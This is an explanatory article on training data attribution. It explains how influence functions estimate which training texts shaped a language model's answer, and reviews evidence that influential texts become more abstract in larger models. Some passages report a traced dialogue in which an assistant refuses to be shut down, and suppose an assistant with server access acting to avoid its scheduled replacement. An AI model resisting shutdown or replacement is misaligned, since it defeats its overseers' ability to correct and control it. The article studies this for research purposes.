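# Growing abstraction of influential training examples in larger language models

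## What it means for a training example to influence an answer

Training data attribution is a branch of machine learning research that studies which texts in a language model's training data contributed to a particular answer. A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer one fragment at a time, using patterns it learned from its training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) describes attribution methods as giving each training document a score proportional to its contribution to a given output. These scores help developers debug models and select data, and they could help determine what the owners of the texts are owed. They are also relevant to how models generalise, that is, how a model uses its training texts to produce an answer that none of them contains.

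### Training and log-probability

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short strings such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. In pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text through the model and gradually adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that it predicts each token better from the tokens before it. A model's size, or scale, usually means its number of parameters. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the training data along with the models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters and a pretraining stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

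Fine-tuning is the shorter training that follows pretraining and turns a general text predictor into something more specific, such as an assistant that follows instructions. Developers use example conversations and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. For the Olmo 3 family, this stage took 45 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the pretraining total, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). That small share understates its importance. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, wrote that the usefulness and safety of assistants depend crucially on fine-tuning, but they traced answers only to pretraining data. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did the same in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The results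 of both studies therefore leave out anything fine-tuning contributed to the answers.

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Multiplying the probabilities it gives to each token of an answer yields the probability of the whole answer. This is tiny for anything longer than a few words, so researchers use its logarithm, the log-probability, which is never above zero and is closer to zero for more likely answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a rise of 1 nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7. For example, raising an answer's log-probability from about −4.6 to −3.6 raises its probability from 1 in 100 to about 2.7 in 100.

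### Influence as a counterfactual

Suppose that someone asks a model for the slope of the line through the points (1,2) and (3,8), and the model answers, correctly, 3. The prompt and the completion together make up the query, whose origin in the training data researchers want to trace. Suppose also that the training data include a web page with an exercise on slopes. To claim that this page influenced the answer is to claim something about a model that nobody has trained. Had the page been missing from the data, or had the data held one more copy of it, the resulting model would have given the same answer with a different probability. For a training text *z*:

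influence of *z* = (log-probability of the completion after training with one more copy of *z*) − (log-probability of the completion after training on the data as they stand)

A value of 1 means the extra copy raises the log-probability of the completion by 1, and a negative value means the extra copy makes the completion less likely. Under this definition, a page can influence an answer without containing it or resembling the question.

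Grosse and colleagues define influence as the effect of adding one copy of an example to the training data, and they treat removing the example as the same effect with the sign reversed. This holds under their approximation, which considers only very small changes. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested it on an image classifier simple enough to compute both effects accurately. They found that removing examples and giving them extra weight ranked the examples differently. They argue that "influence" has no definite meaning until a researcher specifies the behaviour to measure, the change to make to the data, and the retraining process. In the definition above, the behaviour is the log-probability of the completion and the change is one extra copy.

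Retraining on exactly the same data generally produces a different model, because the starting values of the parameters and the selection of texts at each step are random. Comparing a model trained with a text to one trained without it therefore mixes the effect of the text with the effect of chance. To address this, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) defines influence over the whole range of models that a given body of data could produce.

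Small-scale experiments can keep chance out of the comparison. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 models with the GPT-2 design, each with 124 million parameters. Runs that shared a random seed were bit-for-bit identical until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, they either replaced one row in a batch of 256 with text containing a 194-token passage or left the row alone. Fifty steps later, models trained on one of the two fluent passages predicted it better than matched models trained on the other. The advantage was 0.039 nats for one passage and 0.044 for the other, and it appeared under all eight seeds. At the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect it.

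For the first passage, the decline looks real, since the final test could have detected a difference of 0.025 nats. For the second, the smallest difference the test could detect was 0.079 nats, which is larger than the early effect, so some of that effect may have remained undetected. The experiment also measured only how well a model predicted the passage, which is simpler than how a passage affects the answer to another question.

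Nobody can do this for every text a large model was trained on. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million. Ruis and colleagues searched for influential texts in a sample of 5 million documents, a small part of the pretraining data. Retraining once for each of these documents at the Olmo price would cost nearly $14 trillion. Commercial models cost far more to train. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of its released models.

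Researchers therefore estimate the counterfactual, mainly with influence functions. An influence function is a formula that predicts, without retraining, how an extra copy of a training example would affect the model's answer. It uses gradients (the direction in which training on a text moves the parameters) and the curvature of the model's error. The predicted effect is called an influence score.

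### Lexical, thematic and procedural similarity

An influence score is a single number, with no indication of why a text received it. The page with the slope exercise might score highly because it contains the same numbers as the query, because it concerns lines and graphs, or because it works through the same calculation. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) warn in *Under the Influence* that a text can score highly because of a feature that merely tends to occur alongside the one a researcher cares about. To interpret the scores, researchers have to look at the top-ranked texts and decide what they have in common with the query.

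Three kinds of similarity come up repeatedly. Lexical similarity means that two texts share words or strings of tokens. A seating plan that lists the places (1,2) and (3,8) is lexically similar to the slope question, though it has nothing to do with lines. Thematic similarity means that two texts share a subject, situation or attitude, whatever their wording. An essay on the use of graphs in newspapers would be thematically similar to the slope question even if it contained no coordinates or arithmetic.

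Two texts are procedurally similar if they apply or describe the same method, even if their content differs. For example, code that takes the points (10,4) and (15,24), divides the difference in height by the difference in width, and returns 4 is procedurally similar to the question, although none of the coordinates match. One of the influential texts that Ruis and colleagues found for slope questions was a JavaScript function that does the same calculation for any two points.

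That function also fits more than one category. It shares the word "slope" with the question, in one of its comments, and it also covers the same subject and carries out the same method. Classifying it as "procedural" means judging which of these similarities produced its score, and the score alone cannot confirm that judgement. Abstraction, meaning how much influential texts resemble the query in theme or procedure rather than wording, is therefore a matter of degree and depends partly on who classifies the texts.

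Which examples count as influential also depends on the attribution method. Schoenegger and Roth separate methods that use gradients from those that use the model's internal states, plain word overlap, or the output of a separate text-embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. A method that ranks documents by shared words will return documents with shared words, whatever the model's size. Influence functions don't rely on shared wording or meaning, so the likeness among their top-ranked texts can count as a finding about the model.

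Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential texts for an 810-million-parameter model mostly shared strings of tokens with the query, while those for a 52-billion-parameter model shared the query's theme or line of reasoning. Ruis and colleagues later found that, in models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, texts showing how to compute a slope were often influential for questions about slopes. Both studies used models from before 2025.

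### Predicting a model from its data, its procedures or its goals

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a plain-language account of the work by Grosse and colleagues, explains why it matters how influential texts resemble an answer. If a model answered by splicing together passages from its training data, the influential texts should express nearly the same thoughts as the answer. If they share only a theme with the answer, that suggests the model has acquired higher-level concepts. The two cases call for different ways of predicting what the model will do.

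In data-based prediction, we forecast what a model will do in a new situation from the training examples most similar to that situation. In procedure attribution, we assume that the model follows a certain method and predict that it will produce whatever the method yields. In goal attribution, we assume that the model pursues a certain outcome and predict that it will do whatever would bring that outcome about.

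If "similar" means "similar in wording", data-based prediction and procedure attribution are clearly different. A data-based forecast for the slope question would depend on whatever follows (1,2) and (3,8) in the training data, including the seating plan, and could be almost anything, while procedure attribution gives 3. But if the similar examples are the ones that compute a slope from two points, then "the model acts as in similar training examples" also gives 3, and gives the right slope for any other pair of points. The procedure may now be part of what "similar" means, which would make the data-based forecast procedure attribution under another name. It is also possible that the "procedure" is shorthand for a great many examples and will fail on questions those examples don't cover.

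Goals raise the same difficulty. One query that Grosse and colleagues traced is a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. The most influential training texts for their largest model included a science-fiction scene in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. Roughly, these texts share with the query a wish to go on existing. It is not obvious how "the model acts like characters who want to go on existing" differs from "the model pursues its own continued existence".

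The forecasts tend to agree in familiar situations. They can differ in situations that the training data do not cover, where a forecast is most useful because nobody has yet seen what the model does. For a slope question with forty-digit coordinates, procedure attribution predicts a correct answer, because the same method works for numbers of any length. Data-based prediction suggests more errors as worked examples become scarce, and Ruis and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which a model's success at reasoning did depend on how often similar problems occurred in its training data. Another example is the slope between (3,2) and (3,8), which lie on a vertical line, so the usual calculation would divide by zero. The influential JavaScript function has a separate branch for vertical lines, while an influential maths exercise that Ruis and colleagues also reproduce gives only the bare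 formula. A data-based forecaster has to decide which of the two is more similar to the question before making a forecast.

The stakes are higher with goals. An assistant with access to a company's servers might find a message scheduling its replacement. A forecaster who thinks the assistant has the goal of staying in operation will expect it to take any step that works, including steps that no training text describes. A forecaster who relies on the training data will look for similar scenes and expect the assistant to do what happens in them, such as protest, plead or comply. The company would have to restrict everything the assistant could do to the servers if it accepted the first forecast, but could watch for a known list of behaviours if it accepted the second. However, if the relevant similarity is as broad as "agents that avoid their own end by whatever means they have", the data-based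 forecast also covers the undescribed steps, and the company would again have to restrict everything.

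## How influence scores are computed and how accurate they are

An influence function replaces retraining with a calculation on the finished model. The calculation starts from the loss, which is the negative log-probability the model assigns to a text. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over all *N* training texts. We first assume that training ran until this average reached its minimum, so no small change in the parameters could lower it further.

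### From one extra copy to a score

If a training text *z* gets a little extra weight, ε, in the loss (a full extra copy corresponds to ε = 1/*N*), the old parameters no longer minimise the total. A small shift in them would make *z* more probable while barely increasing the loss on the other texts.

To find that shift, let *g* be the gradient of the log-probability of *z*. This is a list with one number per parameter, giving the rate at which the log-probability rises as that parameter increases. Let *H* be the curvature of the average loss, a matrix that gives the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the parameters move. At the minimum the slope is zero, so after a small shift Δ it is about *H*Δ. The new minimum lies where this slope offsets the gain from *z*:

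*H*Δ = ε*g*, and therefore Δ = ε*H*⁻¹*g*

What matters to the researcher is the effect on the answer. Let *q* be the gradient of the completion's log-probability, given the prompt. By the chain rule, multiplying each parameter's shift by the matching entry of *q* and adding up the results gives the change in the answer:

change in the completion's log-probability ≈ ε × (*q* · *H*⁻¹*g*)

The expression in brackets is the influence function, which is the query gradient times the inverse curvature times the training gradient. It is a first-order (linear) estimate of the effect of extra weight, so it is exact only for vanishingly small weights. The factor ε is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

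A model with two parameters shows how curvature can change the ranking. Let the query gradient be (1,1), so that the answer depends equally on both parameters, and let the curvature be 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, with no interaction between them. Text A has gradient (4,0) and text B has gradient (0,1). The dot product with the query gradient is 4 for A and 1 for B, so A ranks first. The influence score divides each gradient component by that parameter's curvature before taking the dot product, which gives 4/10 = 0.4 for A and 1/1 = 1 for B, so B ranks first.

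Text A has the larger gradient, but the extra copy shifts the first parameter only slightly, because the loss on the other training texts rises steeply as that parameter moves. The second parameter can move more easily. Comparing gradients alone therefore overstates the influence of texts whose effect the rest of the data would largely cancel.

### Models that have not reached the minimum

Real language models do not satisfy the assumption about the minimum. They have so many parameters that many settings can fit the data equally well, and developers stop training before the loss settles, to save money and avoid overfitting. In the example, if the second curvature were 0, the formula would divide by zero. If it were −1, as can happen away from a minimum, B would get a score of −1. An extra copy of B would seem to make the answer less likely, even though the gradients of B and the query point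 the same way.

Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that several studies between 2021 and 2023 found influence functions inaccurate for modern neural networks. They rely on a 2022 analysis by Juhan Bae and colleagues, which traced most of the error to these two problems and proposed that the formula should instead estimate the proximal Bregman response function.

This function describes how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it to predict *z* better while keeping it close to its present state. The adjustment minimises the sum of three terms: the loss on *z*, weighted by ε; the average distance between the model's new and old outputs on the training texts (the "Bregman" part); and a penalty on the distance between the new and old parameters (the "proximal" part). When ε is zero, the finished model minimises this sum because both distances are zero, so the calculation has a valid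 starting point however early training stopped.

The resulting score is *q* · (*G* + λ*I*)⁻¹*g*. Here *G* is the Gauss–Newton Hessian, a version of the curvature that treats the model's outputs as changing linearly with its parameters. This curvature is never negative, and the damping term λ*I* adds the same positive amount λ in every direction, so computing the inverse never involves dividing by zero.

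Damping also affects the ranking. Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer. In the two-parameter example, that makes λ 0.55 and gives scores of 0.38 for A and 0.65 for B. At λ = 2, A and B tie at one third each. Above that, A scores higher, as it does under the plain dot product. The choice of λ therefore partly determines how much curvature affects the ranking.

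The new target, the proximal Bregman response, measures how an extra copy of a training example would affect a model that has already finished training. This is narrower than the question that motivated influence scores, which was how the copy would affect the model over the whole course of training, as retraining would show. Grosse and colleagues test how well their scores match the proximal Bregman response but leave open how well that response captures the training effects they ultimately want to understand.

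### Making the curvature affordable

*G* has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 52 billion parameters, it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, too many to store or invert. An older algorithm called LiSSA avoids constructing the full matrix and approaches the answer through repeated small corrections. It often needs thousands of corrections, each of which takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and it has to start again for every query.

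Grosse and colleagues instead used eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC). It builds on a simpler approximation, K-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent. Within a layer, the gradient of each weight is the product of an input and an output gradient, and K-FAC assumes that these two vary independently. It can then approximate the layer's whole curvature with two small matrices, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients.

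A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its full curvature matrix has 16 trillion entries. The two K-FAC matrices for that layer have 1 million and 16 million entries. EK-FAC uses them to find a set of directions, then estimates the curvature along each one from sampled gradients, which adds one number per weight. Inverting the result means dividing by each of those numbers plus the damping, much as in the two-parameter example.

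Researchers have to do this fitting only once per model, but it is a large job. Ruis and colleagues used 100,000 pretraining documents to estimate about 320 billion numbers for their 35-billion-parameter model. To save memory, they also split the small matrices into four blocks and compressed the query gradients. They could run the calculation with and without these shortcuts on a 124-million-parameter model, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.93. The shortcuts therefore lose some accuracy, at least at that size, in addition to any lost by using EK-FAC.

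### Searching the corpus

Once the query gradient and the inverse curvature are computed, scoring a text requires only that text's gradient and a dot product. But computing a gradient for every text would take about as much compute as pretraining the model, and a naive search would repeat that for each query. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to avoid this.

One approach was to filter the corpus with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a standard keyword-search method, and compute influence scores only for the 10,000 best matches. This version of TF-IDF adds up the weights of the query tokens that a document contains, with rarer tokens weighted more heavily. In a corpus of a million documents, a token found in half of them adds about 0.7 to the TF-IDF score, while a token found in only a hundred adds about 9.2, more than a dozen of the common tokens would add together.

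Such a filter favours texts that share words with the question, and it runs before influence scores are computed. A program that calculates slopes with variables named "dy" and "dx", and never uses the word "slope", would probably be excluded for a question about slopes, however much it influenced the answer. Grosse and colleagues warn that the filter significantly biases the results and can hide the most abstract cases. Because the filter does not depend on the model, a small and a large model would receive the same candidates, so the filter alone could not cause a difference between their top-ranked texts. It could still make that difference look smaller than it is.

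The alternative, query batching, uses no filter. The researchers compute the gradient of each text in a random sample of the corpus and compare it with many queries before discarding it. All the query gradients must be in memory at the same time, and each is about as large as the part of the model under study, so the researchers compress them. Grosse and colleagues found that this compression caused negligible error in the scores.

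Query batching removes the preference for shared words, but it leaves most of the corpus unsearched. Grosse and colleagues estimated that, for most queries, they would need to scan about 5 million random texts to find ten that scored as highly as the filter's top ten. They scanned at least 10 million. Ruis and colleagues compared their 5 million documents with about 80 questions per model. In both studies, the "most influential" text is the most influential one in the sample, and the rest of the corpus probably contains more influential ones.

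Grosse and colleagues also discarded some high-scoring texts as spurious. They did this when nearly all of a text's influence came from a handful of its tokens, because such texts often looked irrelevant to the query. They generally showed the highest-scoring text that remained. They do not know whether the discarded texts reflect errors in the algorithm or real influence. The rule isn't based on wording or theme, but its justification rests partly on which texts looked relevant to a human reader, which could affect findings about what influential texts look like.

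### Checks against the proximal Bregman response

Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC by adjusting models directly, following the definition of the proximal Bregman response, and comparing the measured changes with the predicted ones. They began with small networks trained on numerical data and images, where they could make the adjustment accurately. For each network, they scored 500 random training examples and repeated the test with ten different test examples. They then tested an 810-million-parameter language model with five queries, approximating the response with many optimisation steps.

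In every test, EK-FAC scores correlated better with the response than plain gradient dot products did. They were about as accurate as LiSSA's and took far less time to compute for several queries. This is good evidence that the curvature is worth computing and that EK-FAC approximates it well. But the language model tested was the smallest of the four in the study, so the evidence does not directly cover the 52-billion-parameter model, whose influential texts looked most abstract.

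The gradient dot product and EK-FAC also ranked different texts highest when Grosse and colleagues applied both to a sample of 100,000 training texts, using the 810-million-parameter model. For the query in which an assistant refuses to be shut down, the dot product ranked instructions for a craft project first. EK-FAC ranked a talk about the 300 Spartans first, which shares the phrase "as long as possible" with the assistant's reply. For a query that completes "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index", the top text by dot product was a glossary of terms from vehicle history reports, while the top text by EK-FAC explained how that index determines increases in Social Security payments. Of EK-FAC's top 50 texts for this query, 36 contained "consumer price index", "measure" or "inflation", compared with 10 of the top 50 by dot product.

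The comparison shows that influential texts can look related or unrelated to the query depending on the method used. Counting keywords is a reasonable test for a small model answering a factual question, but it would be a poor test for a larger model, because larger models' influential texts are said to often share few words with the query.

### Checks by retraining

A more direct test is to remove the texts with the highest scores, train again, and see whether the model gets worse. Ruis and colleagues did this with fine-tuning data, because repeating pretraining would have taken too much compute. They compared removing examples chosen at random, by EK-FAC influence, and by TracIn, which amounts to a gradient dot product when only the final model is available. After each removal, they fine-tuned the original model five times, with the data in a different order each time.

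The first test used GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Removing 300 random examples left perplexity at 22.15. Removing the 300 with the highest TracIn scores raised it to 22.45, and removing the 300 with the highest EK-FAC scores raised it to 23.05. Removing the most negatively influential examples improved the model's predictions, as expected from the scores, and removing those chosen by EK-FAC again had the largest effect.

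They then tested how removing fine-tuning examples affected the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers, which influence functions do not estimate directly. On DROP, a reading test that includes some arithmetic, the model scored 57% when 2,000 of its 8,000 examples were removed at random, 43% when they were selected with TracIn, and 38% when they were selected with EK-FAC. On RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, removing 2,500 of 10,000 examples gave scores of 81% with random selection, 79% with TracIn and 74% with EK-FAC. EK-FAC had little or no advantage over TracIn when 1,000 examples were removed from DROP, where the two scores were 50% and 49%.

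These experiments show that high-scoring examples matter to the model's performance, including its accuracy. But the experiments are very different from tracing an answer to pretraining data. The fine-tuning sets held a few thousand examples, which the model saw at the very end of its training, while a pretraining text is one of a vast number and may have come early. The researchers also removed hundreds or thousands of examples together, although an influence score estimates the effect of one. Ruis and colleagues point out that removing many at once can have effects that the individual scores don't account for.

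In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) continued training three pretrained models, each on 512 Wikipedia passages in 16 steps of 32. They then replayed the run 50 times, each time leaving out one randomly chosen passage, and recorded how the loss changed on 64 other passages. Every replay started from identical parameters and used settings that made the computation repeatable, so that chance would not affect the comparison. They reported how well each method's ranking of the 50 passages agreed with the ranking from retraining, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

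EK-FAC reached 0.66 for GPT-2, 0.43 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.40 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. The scores therefore help predict the effects of retraining, but for the two larger models the rankings agreed only moderately.

EK-FAC uses only the finished model, so a passage gets the same score whether it appeared in the first training step or the last. This is a serious flaw if influence fades during training, as it seemed to in Speck and Shepard's experiment. Liu and colleagues also tested newer methods that follow a text's effect through the rest of the training run. AdamW-influence accounts for the later updates and for how the training algorithm, AdamW, scales each of them. SOURCE estimates the same process from a few saved versions of the model, and MAGIC differentiates through the entire run.

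| Method | GPT-2 (124 million) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo 3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |
| SOURCE | 0.773 | 0.275 | over disk limit |
| MAGIC | 0.833 | over memory limit | over memory limit |
| AdamW-influence, all parameters | 0.845 | over memory limit | over memory limit |
| AdamW-influence, sample of parameters | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |

Following the training run usually helped, but SOURCE's result for the Qwen model was an exception. For OLMo 3, the version of AdamW-influence that samples the parameters was more accurate than EK-FAC and about twenty times faster. But it needs a record of the training run, which researchers often lack for a model that someone else trained. The test also suits methods that follow the training run, because it measures accuracy against a replay of the same short run. The experiment did not test how well these methods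 would work over the hundreds of thousands of steps in a full pretraining run.

EK-FAC's agreement was lower for the larger models. If its scores become less accurate as models grow, part of the difference between the influential texts of small and large models might come from the method. The experiment can't settle this, because the three models differ in family and original training data as well as size. Random error alone is unlikely to explain the greater abstraction, since it should fill the top of the ranking with unrelated texts rather than texts that share a theme. A systematic error that grew with scale is harder to rule out. Ranking 50 random passages also differs from finding the few highest-scoring texts among millions, which is what the tracing studies do.

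### What a score cannot show

Even an accurate estimate of the proximal Bregman response would miss some kinds of learning. For example, if a model's output is the product of two parameters that are both zero, changing either one alone leaves the output at zero, so the gradient is zero and every training text gets a score of zero. Yet raising both to 1 would raise the output to 1.

Similarly, a text that helped a language model build a new mechanism midway through training may receive a low influence score once the mechanism is in place. Grosse and colleagues give the example of induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Building one requires coordinated changes in several parts of the network, which the straight-line approximation cannot represent. This limits the use of influence scores for studying whether a model has learned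 a procedure, because scores computed at the end of training may miss the texts that first established it.

Both tracing studies also left out the attention parameters. Attention lets the model combine information from different tokens, while the multilayer perceptron layers process each token separately. Grosse and colleagues computed influence only through the perceptron layers, which hold most of the parameters and where earlier research had located factual knowledge, and Ruis and colleagues did the same. They acknowledge that this probably misses some patterns of influence. Induction heads are part of attention, so the omission could matter more for procedures than for facts.

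Evidence from image generators suggests that the choice of parameters can change which kinds of similarity attribution detects. In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, Li, Le and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on pictures labelled by subject, style and background, then traced new images using one group of parameters at a time. Some groups worked better for finding training pictures with the same style, and certain attention components worked best for finding the same background. They propose learning a weight for each group and report more accurate attribution for language models too. However, they learn the weights from the top-ranked examples of an existing method, so the weights can inherit that method's mistakes. The image experiments also don't show whether attention parameters in a language model would favour procedural over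 thematic matches.

Fine-tuning creates a different mismatch. Many of the answers that Grosse and colleagues traced came from a fine-tuned assistant larger than any of the four models they studied. Their scores therefore measure influence on the probability that a smaller, pretrained model assigns to another model's answer. Ruis and colleagues reduced this mismatch by taking both the answers and the query gradients from fine-tuned models, but they took the curvature and training gradients from the pretrained versions of those models. To combine the two, they had to assume that the curvature of the fine-tuning stage is the same in every direction.

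Extending the method to fine-tuning is difficult because many parameter settings fit the small fine-tuning set, and which one training reaches depends on the optimiser and on what the model learned in pretraining. Current influence functions do not model that dependence. In the shutdown example, a high-scoring story can help explain why refusing was a possible response before fine-tuning, but not why the fine-tuned assistant refused rather than consented.

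## The comparison of four model sizes at Anthropic

The claim that influential texts become more abstract as models grow comes from a comparison that Grosse and colleagues published in 2023. They traced the same queries to influential pretraining texts in four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest had about 64 times as many parameters as the smallest, but was much smaller than the largest models of that year. The researchers scanned 10 million or more texts, each 512 tokens long. The queries included simple facts, famous quotations, arithmetic, code, translation and conversations in which an AI assistant plays a role. In a talk about the project, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse said that growing abstraction was probably its most consistent finding.

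### Four queries in the smallest and largest models

In one conversation, a user tells the assistant that it has separate modules for helpfulness and harmlessness, and proposes trading a slightly harmful answer now for a slightly unhelpful one later. The assistant refuses, partly because the deal would encourage "a race to the bottom". For the smallest model, Grosse and colleagues show an influential training example that is an online comment about why people miss the point of parody. Its only evident link to the answer is the phrase "a race to the bottom". For the largest model, they show an article on designing objectives for AI agents, in which a cleaning robot damages a floor while trying a new way to remove stains. The article has the same subject as the conversation but describes a different situation.

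The second conversation is a joke. A user claims to have a condition that makes true statements read as false, requests false answers, and asks who the prime minister of Canada is. The assistant names Justin Bieber and credits him with making Nickelback the official government band and replacing hockey with "ball-in-a-cup". The text shown for the smallest model is a post about Nickelback's Grammy nomination. The text for the largest is a comic piece in which villages on a Scottish island respond to Brexit by setting up their own borders and trade deals.

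Grosse and colleagues also divided each score among the tokens of the training text. The Nickelback post's influence was concentrated on words that it shares with the answer, although the post is also sarcastic and so could count as a match in tone. The smallest model's top 50 texts all contained keywords from the query and had no deeper connection with it, while the largest model's top 50 contained political satire, fake news and parodies of public figures.

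The arithmetic example is a school problem. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the assistant works out that she sold 72 in total. The influential training text for the smallest model is a court document about an elevator accident, in which the parties dispute whether certain clips count as safety devices. The text for the largest model explains a puzzle about friendship by adding up and averaging how many friends each of four girls has. It matches the school problem in procedure, at least loosely, because both work through a sum step by step. The two also have some lexical similarity, since both are about numbers of friends.

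The clearest procedural match comes from computer code. A binary search finds a value in a sorted list by checking the middle item, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating. Grosse and colleagues took a program that does this and replaced its informative names with single letters, so that its purpose could be inferred only from its structure. The influential text for the smallest model repeats the letters A, B and C. The influential text for the largest model is a binary search in a different programming language, Java, with ordinary names such as "left", "right" and "mid".

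The table gives a score and a factor for each of these eight texts. If the score were exact, one extra copy of the text would multiply the probability of the whole answer by that factor.

| Query | Smallest model: score | Factor | Largest model: score | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade between modules | 0.681 | 1.98 | 0.126 | 1.13 |
| Parody of Canadian politics | 2.570 | 13.07 | 0.096 | 1.10 |
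| Natalia's clips | 0.411 | 1.51 | 0.081 | 1.08 |
| Binary search | 0.149 | 1.16 | 0.015 | 1.02 |

### Why the largest model's scores are lower

In all four cases, the largest model's text has the lower score, by a factor of 5 to 27. A lower score does not make the abstract connection weaker or less real. Grosse and colleagues do not explain the gap, but the mathematics of the score suggests some reasons for it.

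One difference between the models is that the larger ones predict text better. If a model assigns probability *p* to the token that comes next, the log-probability of that token rises at a rate of 1 − *p* as the model's raw output for it increases. The rate is 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01, but only 0.05 for one with probability 0.95, so tokens the model already expects add little to the gradient. This applies to both the query and the training text, and the score multiplies their gradients. The curvature shrinks as predictions improve, which offsets part of the effect.

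A larger model may also have learned an answer from more texts, so one more copy of any of them makes less difference. And the damping depends on the average curvature in each layer, which differs between models, so the scores are not on a common scale.

Some of the smallest model's scores are too high to take literally. For a question about a babysitter's wages, its highest-scoring text was about German politics and had a score of 9.924. If that score were accurate, adding one more copy of the text to the training data would make the answer about 20,000 times as likely. It is much more likely that the linear estimate fails there. Rankings within one model are safer to interpret than differences in score between models.

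### Influence spread over many texts

Even the highest-ranked text accounts for very little of an answer. In the largest model, Grosse and colleagues rarely found scores above 0.1, and none of the eight queries they plotted had a text with a score above 1. If an answer had a log-probability of −50, a text with a score of 0.1 would raise it to −49.9, which is 1/500 of the way to certainty. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model learned these answers from many texts.

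In the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1% of texts carried between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. This measure is crude because it leaves out negative scores. If many texts raise or lower the probability roughly at random, their effects largely cancel out, but counting only the increases makes these texts look important. Grosse and colleagues therefore suspect that the true concentration is higher.

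They also fitted curves to the 500 highest scores from a scan of more than 5 million texts. For most queries, the best fit was a power law, in which each doubling of the score reduces the number of texts that reach it by the same factor. Such a distribution has a heavy tail, so very high scores are rare but less rare than under a bell curve. For three of the eight queries, the fitted curve had infinite variance. A statistical test rejected the power law for two queries, including one of those three, so the exact shape is uncertain.

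Anthropic describes the result as lying between the extremes of a model that splices together a handful of texts and one that draws equally on millions. Conclusions about abstraction call for caution because the published examples for each query come from the very top of the top 1%. In a scan of 10 million texts, that 1% is 100,000 texts, and those below the published examples may resemble the query in other ways.

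### English texts and questions in Korean and Turkish

Translating a query removes the words it shares with a training text while keeping its meaning. Grosse and colleagues took two English queries: the dialogue in which an assistant refuses to be shut down and the sentence "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen". For each model, they found the ten most influential texts, all in English. They then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish and computed the influence of the same texts on the translations.

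In the smallest model, the English texts had almost no influence on the translated queries. Their influence grew with each increase in model size. In the largest model, according to Grosse's talk, the English texts were as influential for the Korean and Turkish versions of the shutdown dialogue as for the English original.

This is stronger evidence than the pairs of examples because it doesn't depend on a reader's opinion about what two texts have in common. The researchers changed the wording, kept the meaning roughly constant and measured how the score changed. The sentence about water is especially useful because it states a simple fact, and for simple facts in English the influential texts tend to contain the answer's own words at every model size. Translating the query shows that the largest model's connection to those texts does not depend on the words alone.

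The test leaves two other explanations open. First, each model had its own top ten texts, and the smallest model's texts for the shutdown dialogue mostly shared phrases with the dialogue, such as "continue existing". Translation removed those phrases, leaving little to produce any influence. Using the same ten texts for all four models would show whether the smallest model also fails to connect a Korean question with an English text on the same theme. Second, the smallest model may be poor at Korean and Turkish. If it struggles to predict ordinary Korean words, most of the query gradient will concern the language itself, and an English story would do little to improve those predictions.

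### Wording and theme in different layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, from the lowest, which receives the tokens, to the highest, which produces the prediction. Because the EK-FAC approximation treats the layers as independent, the total influence score is the sum of the scores for each layer. Grosse and colleagues used these layer scores to examine where in the largest model the influence arises.

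Averaged over 50 queries and the top 500 texts for each, the influence was spread almost evenly across the layers, but it was much less even for individual queries. It was concentrated in the upper layers for simple facts and famous quotations, and in the middle layers for arithmetic, code and translation. For conversations in which the assistant played a role, it was mostly in the middle layers, with some in the lowest and highest. The smallest model had a roughly similar pattern for facts, quotations and most of the role-playing conversations, but no clear pattern for arithmetic or code.

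They then ranked texts again using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers, and for efficiency included only the 10,000 highest-scoring texts from the original scan. One query was the sentence about inflation and the Consumer Price Index. With the upper third, the top text explained how India measures retail inflation, and with the lower third it was a news item on the latest American inflation figures. Both texts name the index. With the middle third, the top text was a guide to economic indicators such as the trade deficit, personal income and consumer confidence, and it doesn't mention the index.

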